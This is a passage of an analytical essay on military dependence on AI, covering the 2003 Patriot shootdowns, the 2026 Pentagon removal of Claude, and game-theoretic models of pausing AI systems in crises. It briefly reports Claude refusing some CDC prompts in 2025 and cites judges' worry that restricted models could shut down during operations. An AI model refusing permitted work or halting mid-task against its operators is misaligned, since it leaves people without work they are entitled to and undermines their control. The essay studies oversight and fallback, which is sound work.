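The two groups hardly differed in algorithm aversion, and the high figures are misleading because they seem to include people whose first answer was already right and so had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of these rounds should have included it. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so they can hardly have left out the rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often people reject good advice.

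The experiment also didn't test the problem that matters most for a fallback, which is whether people form their own judgement when they see the software's answer first. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, so they all had a view of their own to defend, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box on the image from the start. The experiment also couldn't test what people miss when the software raises no alert. The cadets probably had better conditions for independent judgement than officers would have in a headquarters, though a headquarters could copy those conditions by hiding the box on some images until the analyst had answered.

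Working with AI doesn't always weaken people's judgement. Probasco reports that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do that because they still had some idea of what the right answer should be.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army had weakened the experience, skills and judgement of its Patriot crews well before the invasion of Iraq. Patriot, the Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft, used a much older kind of automation. Its computers classify each object the radar detects and, according to MIT Technology Review, display the results to the crew as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

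John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less risk of hitting the wrong thing. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use this mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to direct each shot, and the Army was delighted with it. The Army then cut Patriot crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, without effect.

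In March 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The unit had less than 10 seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

Commanders now wanted a second look before any shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby, but they left the system itself in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

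After that, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight, because crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to engage.

Both orders were meant to take control back from a machine during a war. The standby order paused the launchers but left the decision to fire with the computer, so the order that ended the pause was also an order to shoot. The Air Force's rule was a form of reversion, returning the decision to people who often could not have made it in time. It did no harm only because the missile attacks had ended.

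The investigators blamed automation only in part. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot units also had poor links to other air defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone". Crews had also learned to trust the largely automatic system's software. That would have made sense in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq they had to pick out nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights.

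An Army board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" in Patriot crews' training, according to Hawley's 2007 report, which also describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training never included this. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The choice of training caused that decay at least as much as the automation did. The briefing urged units to operate manually. In a third incident, a crew had left its battery on automatic while taking cover, and the radar misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy, after which the F-16 fired on the battery.

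The crews could in principle have stopped the shots, but Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and few people stay alert through that. Crews were also slow to regain their skills. When the Army tested improved software about three years after the war, crews again fired on friendly aircraft far too often, and training for the test had not met its goals.

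### Whether AI frees people for harder judgements

Supporters of military AI can fairly reply that manual work was never very good. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) summarises their case that the software reduces the mental load on commanders and relieves the slowness, confusion and bottlenecks that have always hampered human headquarters. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as inefficient and prone to error. Cukor's estimate of how analysts once spent their time suggests that their work involved plenty of drudgery.

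People also sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Patriot's record in 2003 also supports automation. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, at least eight of them successfully, and none did any damage. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm human operators and that a high level of automation is then necessary.

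This is a good argument for using AI and against assuming that a headquarters becomes safer when it reverts to manual work, but it doesn't show that the headquarters could manage without AI. Whether the software frees people for harder judgements depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. In the earlier example, 20 people with AI handle 1,000 items a day, which leaves each person less than 10 minutes per item in an eight-hour shift, compared with over an hour and a half when working by hand. The AI does most of the work on each item, but the person has about a tenth of the time to question the result. Army leaders hope for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Probasco. If a cell of 20 had to make them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

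Suppose that the headquarters keeps 100 people instead. With the AI running, each has 48 minutes per item, enough to study the raw image before looking at the label. Without the AI, the same 100 people can handle 500 items a day if they have stayed in practice, so f is 0.5 instead of 0.1. This requires 80 extra posts, which will look wasteful whenever the software works.

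## Changing or losing a supplier in wartime

Extra analysts protect a headquarters against losing all its AI. If the problem is with one company's model, the headquarters can instead try to replace it with another company's. The Pentagon did this on a large scale in 2026, when it ordered the removal of Claude, Anthropic's language model, from its systems during the war on Iran.

### The dispute over Claude

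Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It kept these two because it thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that AI enables forms of surveillance existing law doesn't address. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Pentagon leaders also feared losing the software during a fight. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine,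 but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then warned Hegseth that the department might depend on one software provider with no alternative.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not have stopped Claude during an operation. Anthropic had no access to the model once the military had installed it, and could not directly see how the military used it. The restrictions existed only in the contract. By August the government's lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into the model.

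The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard a parallel case, was more worried about later versions. Anthropic shapes each new Claude through training, and the court said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both courts can be right. The installed version would keep running through a week-long crisis whatever Anthropic thought of the operation, but a military that had fallen out with its supplier would be stuck with an ageing model over a few years.

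A model can also refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. The military's version had looser terms and no safeguard that could intervene in real time, so the incident is only weak evidence of what would happen in a headquarters.

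### From the order to the last rulings

- 27 February 2026: President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from its contracts. Anthropic received the notice the next day.
- 6 March: The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most.
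- 7 March: Ma reported that the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran, where AI was helping it identify possible targets quickly.
- 20 March: A Marine Corps colonel said that the Corps would not use Claude in its Maven system, according to Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.
- 26 March: Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in the first round of the California case, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* recounts.
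- 8 April: The appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the parallel case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order.
- 8 June: The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
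- 13 July: TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September.
- 27 August: Judge Lin struck down the designation that the Pentagon had made under one of two laws.
- 10 September: Michael said that about 90 percent of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the statement.
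- 25 September: The appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.
- 11 October: Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, announced on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, as Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports.
- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

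The 180 days, counted from 6 March, ended on 2 September. By Michael's own figure, about a tenth of the work had still not moved eight days later, so the department missed its deadline unless it had extended it. Michael did not say whether the 90 percent measured systems, users or the amount of work, and the last tenth may well have been the hardest part.

The deadline was also long for a crisis, nearly five times the 38 days of heavy strikes on Iran. A commander who discovered a dangerous fault in Claude on the first day of such a campaign could not have waited that long for a replacement.

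### Two courts, two answers

The rulings conflict partly because the laws differ. Judge Lin applied a narrower procurement statute and found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Lin's ruling cites the Pentagon's conduct as evidence. Days before the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had suggested using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. Straight after the ban, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and told the company, "we are very close here."

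The appeals court's majority held that a supplier can pose a risk under a 2018 supply-chain law even if its motives are good. It also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into how each contractor was using Claude. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges took seriously the possibility that restricted models could shut down and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and sabotage rather than at a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product.

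Replacing Claude with another model does little to address one of the judges' concerns. At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability alone could justify calling it a risk, and one described the model as a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability is the problem, a model from OpenAI or xAI has it too, and only reversion would remove it from the headquarters.

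The litigation may also affect which companies are willing to supply the next model. Seventeen former national security officials warned that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported in October 2026. If companies stay away for fear of being blacklisted, the Pentagon will have fewer replacements to choose from. So far the largest American developers have been willing to supply it. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and models from xAI and Google followed.

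### What took the time

Replacing the model itself is quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is simple to take one model out and install another, and the magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* puts the time at minutes. It takes longer for staff to get the new model approved, adapt everything they built for the old one, and learn how the new one fails.

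The best-known estimate of certification time comes from Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe. He told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. A company new to such work may also need a security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months.

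If Saunders's estimate had applied to everything, the Pentagon would have finished between March and September 2027. Michael's figures suggest that it moved much faster. Officials may have hurried the approvals, or the platform's existing certification may have covered much of what a new model needed. The public record doesn't show which, but the difference matters for planning the next replacement. If officials saved time by cutting checks, they may have let in faults that those checks would have caught.

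The second job was rebuilding the software that relied on the old model. Maven used many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of Reuters' sources expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. For example, a workflow might read the overnight reports, pick out those that mention a bridge, and pass the coordinates to a map. A new model may write the coordinates in a different format. If the map rejects them, somebody will notice and correct the workflow, but if it accepts them and puts the marker in the wrong place, the staff may not notice until they act on it.

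A military has to know which workflows depend on a supplier before it can rebuild them. The Pentagon had to order contractors, including large defence firms, to find out and report how much they relied on Anthropic. Some of their products contained Claude, and others included code that engineers had written with its help. That code keeps working without Claude, but the engineers have lost the tool they used to maintain it.

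Users also had to learn how a different model behaves. People who have worked with Claude for months know which requests it handles badly and which answers to check twice. Kahn worries about automation bias early in such a change, because users will look for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. The most experienced users have the most to unlearn, since they built the most elaborate workflows. Retraining each of Maven's more than 100,000 users for even two hours would take over 200,000 working hours, although many of them may never use the language tools.

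Some people deliberately delayed the move away from Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. They had reason to wait, since Anthropic won in court within weeks of the order and the two sides had kept negotiating. An office that moved at once risked paying to leave Claude and then paying again to return. Contractors similarly had to choose between committing fully to a new supplier and dismantling the old arrangement in a way that let them restore it quickly.

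Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the Pentagon wanted another supplier. The order also relied on Anthropic to keep providing the service for up to six months. Anthropic argued in court that this reliance was hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger to national security, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A supplier that had gone bankrupt or come under a hostile state's control would not have provided such help.

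A few tasks went back to people. One official told Reuters that staff were using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, which they had previously asked Claude to do. This is one of the few public examples in this episode of staff returning to manual work. Nobody has published how many staff did it, for how long, or how much slower they were. They did it because the replacement wasn't ready, and they could do it only because they still had the data in a form that Excel could open.

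### When did Maven stop using Claude?

Officials, Palantir and the BBC's sources give accounts that don't fit together.

| Who | Account | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael, Pentagon, 10 September | All Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" | Michael led the department's side of the dispute |
| Shyam Sankar, Palantir, 11 October | The Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational effect | Palantir sells the ability to switch models |
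| Sources who spoke to the BBC | Claude was still in Maven shortly before the October announcement | The sources were describing a classified system from which little evidence is public |

The first and third accounts contradict each other unless "Maven" refers to different things in each. Palantir might have made a new model the standard choice in the summer and left Claude running in some older workflows. Michael could then have said that the work had moved while a user could still find Claude in the system. This is a guess, but software migrations usually go this way. Replacements were reportedly still being tested on classified systems in June, so "months ago" may have meant two or three months at most.

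Sankar's claim that the change had no operational effect is hard to assess because neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published a comparison. A useful comparison would give the time and error rate for the same tasks before and after the change. The list of targets in Iran was also mostly exhausted by October, so a slower or less accurate Maven would have done less visible harm than in March.

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Both accounts may have been accurate at the time. Developers release new versions every few months, so a replacement that would have been worse in March could easily have been better by September.

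One official at the September conference said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The comparison was mainly about what the government lets models connect to. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, did not allow this official to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. GenAI.mil is separate from Maven, so the remark doesn't refute Sankar, but it shows how a department could replace a model with an equally good one and still lose most of the benefit if it failed to rebuild the connections.

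### An exchange that the Pentagon chose

The removal shows that a military can change its main language model within about seven months, during and after a war, if other suppliers are willing to replace it and the old supplier keeps the service running. It is also evidence that Claude was not yet too entrenched to remove, even though Michael admitted that the company was "deeply embedded" in the department.

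The case is weak evidence about working without AI. The Pentagon chose when to switch and gave itself months to do it, and its staff had either Claude or another model for nearly all of that time. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, so a planner without AI would have a fallback share of 0.001. That is a tenth of what the comparison of the 2003 targeting cell with the 18th Airborne Corps implies. Sankar's company sells the software, and he gave no method for the figure. But even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the loss from working without AI would still be large, and replacing Claude with ChatGPT did not test it.

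Relying on one supplier made the episode worse. Claude had been the only model authorised for classified work, so its replacements had to be approved after the dispute began. Michael called this dependence a mistake regardless of one's view of Anthropic, because any single model might fall behind its rivals. If a second model had already been approved and in use, the Pentagon could have moved some of the work in days, though developers would still have had to adapt the workflows.

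### Three services withdrawn from outside

Armed forces don't always choose when to lose a supplier. In three recent cases, a company or an allied government withdrew a service that a military was using: satellite links, intelligence, and cloud storage with AI tools. Only the last involved AI directly, but an AI-supported command system needs all three. Without a data link, for example, the model can't receive data or send back results.

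| Service withdrawn | Notice | Duration | Reported effect | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, 2022 | None | Unclear | Lost drone video and artillery data; a failed encirclement | None ready at the front |
| US intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 | Almost none | About a week | Less warning and less targeting data; effect on the fighting disputed | Ukrainian and European intelligence |
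| Microsoft services for an Israeli unit, September 2025 | Days formally, about seven weeks in practice | No announced end | None, according to an Israeli official | Moving the data elsewhere |

Ukrainian troops use Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to send drone video and direct artillery. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukrainian forces were advancing there. At least a hundred terminals lost service. According to a Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces, the troops lost contact and failed to surround Russian forces in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine retook the town later that autumn. SpaceX disputed the report, and nobody has measured how much the outage contributed to the failure.

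Accounts of that autumn often confuse this outage with two other incidents. In the first, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. By Musk's account, coverage there had never been on, so SpaceX was refusing to start a service rather than cutting one off. In the second, in late October, another 1,300 terminals went offline because of unpaid bills, CNN reported. SpaceX was charging $2,500 a month for each terminal, or $3.25 million a month in all. Ukraine had foreseen that problem and asked Britain to pay. The soldiers near Kherson had no such warning, and they could hardly have laid a cable as a substitute while advancing.

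The American government caused the second cut-off, and Ukraine had no say in when it began or ended. After President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the White House, the director of the CIA confirmed on 5 March 2025 that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The satellite company Maxar also suspended Ukrainian users' access to an American government service that supplied its images. Washington lifted the pause on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia.

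Ukrainian officers told Time magazine that they had lost early warning of Russian aircraft taking off, and one blamed the pause for hundreds of deaths. In the same week, Russian troops broke through in Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukraine had partly occupied since August 2024. The offensive would probably have made progress without the pause, because Russian drones had been attacking Ukraine's only good supply road there for weeks. Accounts differ on how much intelligence the United States held back. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence, which helped, but no European country had nearly as many satellites as the United States.

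Sharing could resume at once after the pause because the staff, computers and data links were still in place on both sides. A week is too short for people to forget how to use a service or for another supplier to replace it. Trust recovers more slowly, and a commander who has lost a source once may hesitate to rely on it in the next operation.

The Microsoft case was far milder. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September announced it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official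 told reporters that the decision had not harmed the military's capabilities.

An official has an obvious reason to say so, and nobody outside has checked the claim. It is plausible for the stored recordings, because a file is much the same on another company's computers. It is less plausible for the AI services, because any workflow the unit had built on them would need the same kind of rebuilding as Maven's. Microsoft also left some of its services, including cybersecurity, in place.

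The Israeli unit had warning and another supplier to turn to, while the soldiers near Kherson had neither. Warning alone would have helped Ukraine less in March 2025, because even with the six months that the Pentagon gave itself to replace Claude, Ukraine could not have found another supplier with as many satellites as the United States.

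## Why pausing an AI system can look dangerous in a crisis

Unlike the soldiers near Kherson, who had no say in losing their satellite links, a commander who can choose to switch off a doubtful AI system may still leave it on for fear that the enemy will attack while it is off. This can happen even when the headquarters has an off switch, practised analysts and a second model ready to run.

A crisis tends to give officers more reason to doubt an AI system and less time to check it. In a quiet month, an image-recognition model processes mostly familiar terrain and vehicles, and an analyst can spend an afternoon on an odd result. In a crisis, the enemy moves its forces in unusual ways, jams sensors and puts out decoys, so the model is more likely to be wrong and the analyst has only minutes to find out. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, argues that AI makes this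 worse by shortening the time for decisions, so officers check that a recommendation followed the procedure and stop asking whether it is right. Vuletić bases this argument on theories of accidents in complex systems and offers no data, though the Patriot crews of 2003, who had seconds to decide, behaved much as the argument predicts.

In one of Vuletić's examples, a program combines intelligence from many sources and classifies some ambiguous readings as hostile movement. The label appears on the shared displays, and each level of command treats it as fact. A commander who suspects a mistake must then consider switching off the system that is reporting an attack.

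### A rule for one state

A simple rule sets out what the commander has to weigh. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong, and H the harm that a pause avoids if it is. The expected benefit of pausing is pH. Let q be the chance that the enemy attacks during the pause, and D the extra damage the force would suffer in that attack without the system. The fallback makes up a share f of what the system did, so the expected cost of pausing is qD(1 − f). The commander should pause when

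pH > qD(1 − f).

The following values are illustrative and don't describe any real system: p = 0.05, H = 100, q = 0.1 and D = 80, with H and D in the same unit of harm. Pausing avoids an expected harm of 5 but, without a fallback, causes an expected harm of 8. The commander should therefore keep the system running, even though it has a one-in-twenty chance of being badly wrong. Pausing is the better choice only if 8(1 − f) is less than 5, so f must exceed 0.375. The rough estimates of f for the Iran campaign, 0.1 on the first day and 0.3 later, are both too low, and raising f depends on staffing and practice.

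| Illustrative case | Benefit (pH) | Cost with no fallback (qD) | Fallback share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5 | 8 | Above 0.375 |
| Attack twice as likely (q = 0.2) | 5 | 16 | Above 0.69 |
| Error half as likely (p = 0.025) | 2.5 | 8 | Above 0.69 |
| Error twice as likely (p = 0.1) | 10 | 8 | None |
| Extra damage halved (D = 40) | 5 | 4 | None |

Of the five quantities, a military can measure only f beforehand, by switching the system off in an exercise and counting what the staff produce. War games can give rough figures for H and D. Nobody can know p or q in practice. Records of past mistakes give a value of p for ordinary days, but they are little help in estimating it for a day when the enemy may have tampered with the data. The value of q depends on the enemy's intentions, which may change once the enemy hears about the pause.

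That matters because the decision is very sensitive to both. With no fallback, the commander in the example should carry on if p is 0.05 and pause if it is 0.09, and no staff officer can tell those two values apart during a night of alarms. Two honest officers could apply the rule to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. The rule is therefore more useful before a crisis, when planners can use it to identify which preparations would make a pause acceptable, than during one.

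One way to prepare is to shorten the pause. If the chance of attack during a full day is q = 0.1, and the danger is the same in every hour, the chance during six hours is about 0.026. The expected loss from pausing with no fallback falls from 8 to about 2. A staff that could find the fault in six hours instead of a day could justify pausing even with no fallback, if it could also restart the system promptly.

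The rule also makes pausing look safer than it is, because it counts only the extra damage the force suffers with its AI off and assumes the enemy is equally likely to attack either way. Suppose instead that the pause raises the chance of attack from 0.05 to 0.1, and that an attack would do 200 units of damage even with the AI working. The higher chance of attack then adds 10 units of expected damage, twice the benefit of pausing, and no value of f can make up for it. A fallback helps in this case only if the enemy knows about it and concludes that the pause offers no opening.

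### Two states with the same doubts

The enemy may distrust its own AI just as much. Suppose two states in a crisis must each decide whether to pause their AI without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are again illustrative.

| This state's choice | The other state pauses | The other state carries on |
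|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Carry on | 3 | 2 |

Let r be the probability that the other state pauses. The average payoff is 4r for pausing and 3r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + r for carrying on. Pausing is better only when 4r is greater than 2 + r, so a state should pause only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause too.

Each state in this game would rather pause together (4) than carry on while the other pauses (3), so neither wants to take advantage of the other. But if each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will pause, both will carry on and get 2 instead of 4.

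A fallback makes pausing alone less disastrous. If it raises the lone pauser's payoff from 0 to 1, the expected payoff from pausing becomes 4r + (1 − r), and the threshold falls to one half. The two governments that each saw a 60 percent chance of the other pausing would now both pause. A fallback might also reduce what the other side gains by carrying on alone, because the side that pauses is less exposed. If that payoff also fell from 3 to 2.5, the threshold would drop to 0.4.

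This argument depends on the order of the payoffs. If catching the other side with its AI off were worth 5 instead of 3, each state would do better to keep its own AI running whatever it expected the other to do, and reassurance would be pointless. Which situation real rivals are in is an empirical question about what they want, and they have good reason to hide that.

### Reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in nuclear war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war neither wanted. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each may suspect that the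 other has the same fear.

In one of Schelling's examples, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack, and −0.5 if it is caught by surprise. These outcomes rank in the same order as in the pausing game. Schelling then supposed that each side might attack by mistake or out of irrationality, and that both know how likely this is. With these payoffs, the two sides' fears do not build on each other until a small risk becomes a large one. If each side's chance of such an attack is below one half, neither chooses to attack, and the risk stays as it was. If even one side's chance is above one half, the other chooses to attack to be safe, the first side foresees this, and both attack.

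The same reasoning applies to pausing. Suppose that when a government orders a pause, some of its forces may carry on because the order gets lost or nobody can reach the contractor who has the password. If both sides know that the chance of this is 30 percent, each can be 70 percent confident that the other will pause, and both do, but at 35 percent neither does. Confusion within one government about who can halt an AI system therefore gives the other a reason to keep its own running.

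Schelling concluded that a state can gain by making its opponent more secure. In the pausing game, a state with a fallback will pause at 50 percent confidence, while a rival without one needs 67 percent. The first state would be better off if the rival had a fallback too, because the rival would then pause at a lower level of confidence.

In Schelling's analysis, fear snowballs when people act on nerves instead of calculation, or when each side relies on a warning system that makes mistakes. Such a system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that grows more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. The added false alarms make that state more dangerous to its opponent, which adjusts its own system in the same way. Both end up with more false alarms than they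 would have if they had chosen together.

A headquarters could make an AI warning system more sensitive by lowering the level of confidence at which it reports a threat. This would mean changing one setting, and the other side couldn't see the change. Schelling thought that agreements to make warning systems less sensitive would fail for this reason, because so much depends on how long people will wait to be sure. An agreement to have no system at all would be easier to check, but even that may not be true with AI, since a computer looks much the same from outside whether or not it is running the model.

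Invisibility has one advantage for a state that pauses. An enemy can't exploit a pause that it doesn't know about, so a short, secret pause may be much safer than the game suggests. But a secret pause can't reassure anyone either, and the other state will not pause in return. The secret might not last long with a system as widely used as Maven, and a sudden drop in the number of strikes would give it away sooner. A government therefore has to decide whether it wants the pause to fix a fault, in which case it should keep quiet, or to calm the crisis, in which case it has to tell the enemy and find some way to be believed. (Agreements to pause together are an attempt at the second.)

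Recent writers on AI and crisis bargaining also worry about runaway fear. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a report by a Harvard Kennedy School study group, warns that relying too heavily on AI in decisions could lead to unintended fighting and leave less room for diplomacy to stop it. The report doesn't explain in detail how this would happen. Vuletić describes one way it could, in which an enemy slightly distorts the data going into an automated detection system, the system triggers a defensive move, and the effects spread before anybody notices the distortion. No real crisis has yet shown this happening, so the best test of the general idea comes from a much older technology.

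### Germany's mobilisation in 1914

On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise from the next day (German History in Documents and Images, *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*). The war plan was to send most of the army west to defeat France in about forty days, before Russia was ready, and then turn it east. When it briefly seemed that France might stay neutral, the Kaiser asked Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the army east at once.

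Moltke refused. He is supposed to have said that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised," because the arrangements had taken a year and could not be altered. They involved 11,000 trains running ten minutes apart. The wording comes from a popular retelling on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), so it may not be exact.

Hermann von Staab, who ran the General Staff's railway department, learned of this conversation only after the war. According to HistoryNet, he took it as an insult to his department and in 1925 published a book to show that the railways could have moved four armies, a million men, to the east in ten days.

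Moltke and Staab could both have been right. Germany might have been able to carry a million soldiers across the country, but it had no current plan for supplying them or deciding where they should attack. Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) explains that Moltke had cancelled the eastern deployment plan in 1913, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first fighting France. Staab was defending his professional honour and had years to do the calculations, while the Kaiser needed an answer that evening.

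If Staab's figures were sound, Moltke mistook the limits of his own preparations for the limits of the railways. Officers could easily make the same mistake with AI. A staff that has never tried to work without its software may tell a minister that it can't operate without it, and the minister has no way to check. Germany's politicians were in that position partly by choice, since they had explicitly approved the military's planning, Stein notes.

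The Kaiser had asked to swap one plan for another, which is closer to replacing a system than pausing it. A pause would have meant holding the army at the frontier, which he seems to have thought possible. In a telegram to King George V, quoted by the hobby site Weapons and Warfare, he wrote that he could not countermand the mobilisation for "technical reasons" but would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. A modern commander can similarly let the AI keep compiling targets while forbidding anyone to strike them. This helps if the worry is escalation, but not if the model is faulty.

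Holding back would still have been risky for Germany. France had ordered its own mobilisation that afternoon, and the German plan depended on moving faster than Russia. Each day of waiting would have reduced that advantage, so Germany's payoff from pausing alone was close to zero. Pausing an AI model is easier to reverse, because a commander can restart it in minutes, although the backlog may take days to clear. An army that had turned its trains around could not simply turn them back.

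In the historian Barbara Tuchman's account of 1914, which became a famous warning, heads of state tried to step back but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg disputes this in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), and suspects that the story has been popular because it excuses the politicians. Russia's ministers decided on 24 and 25 July to begin preparing for war, knowing that Germany might respond. They hoped to keep the measures secret, which suggests that they understood the danger.

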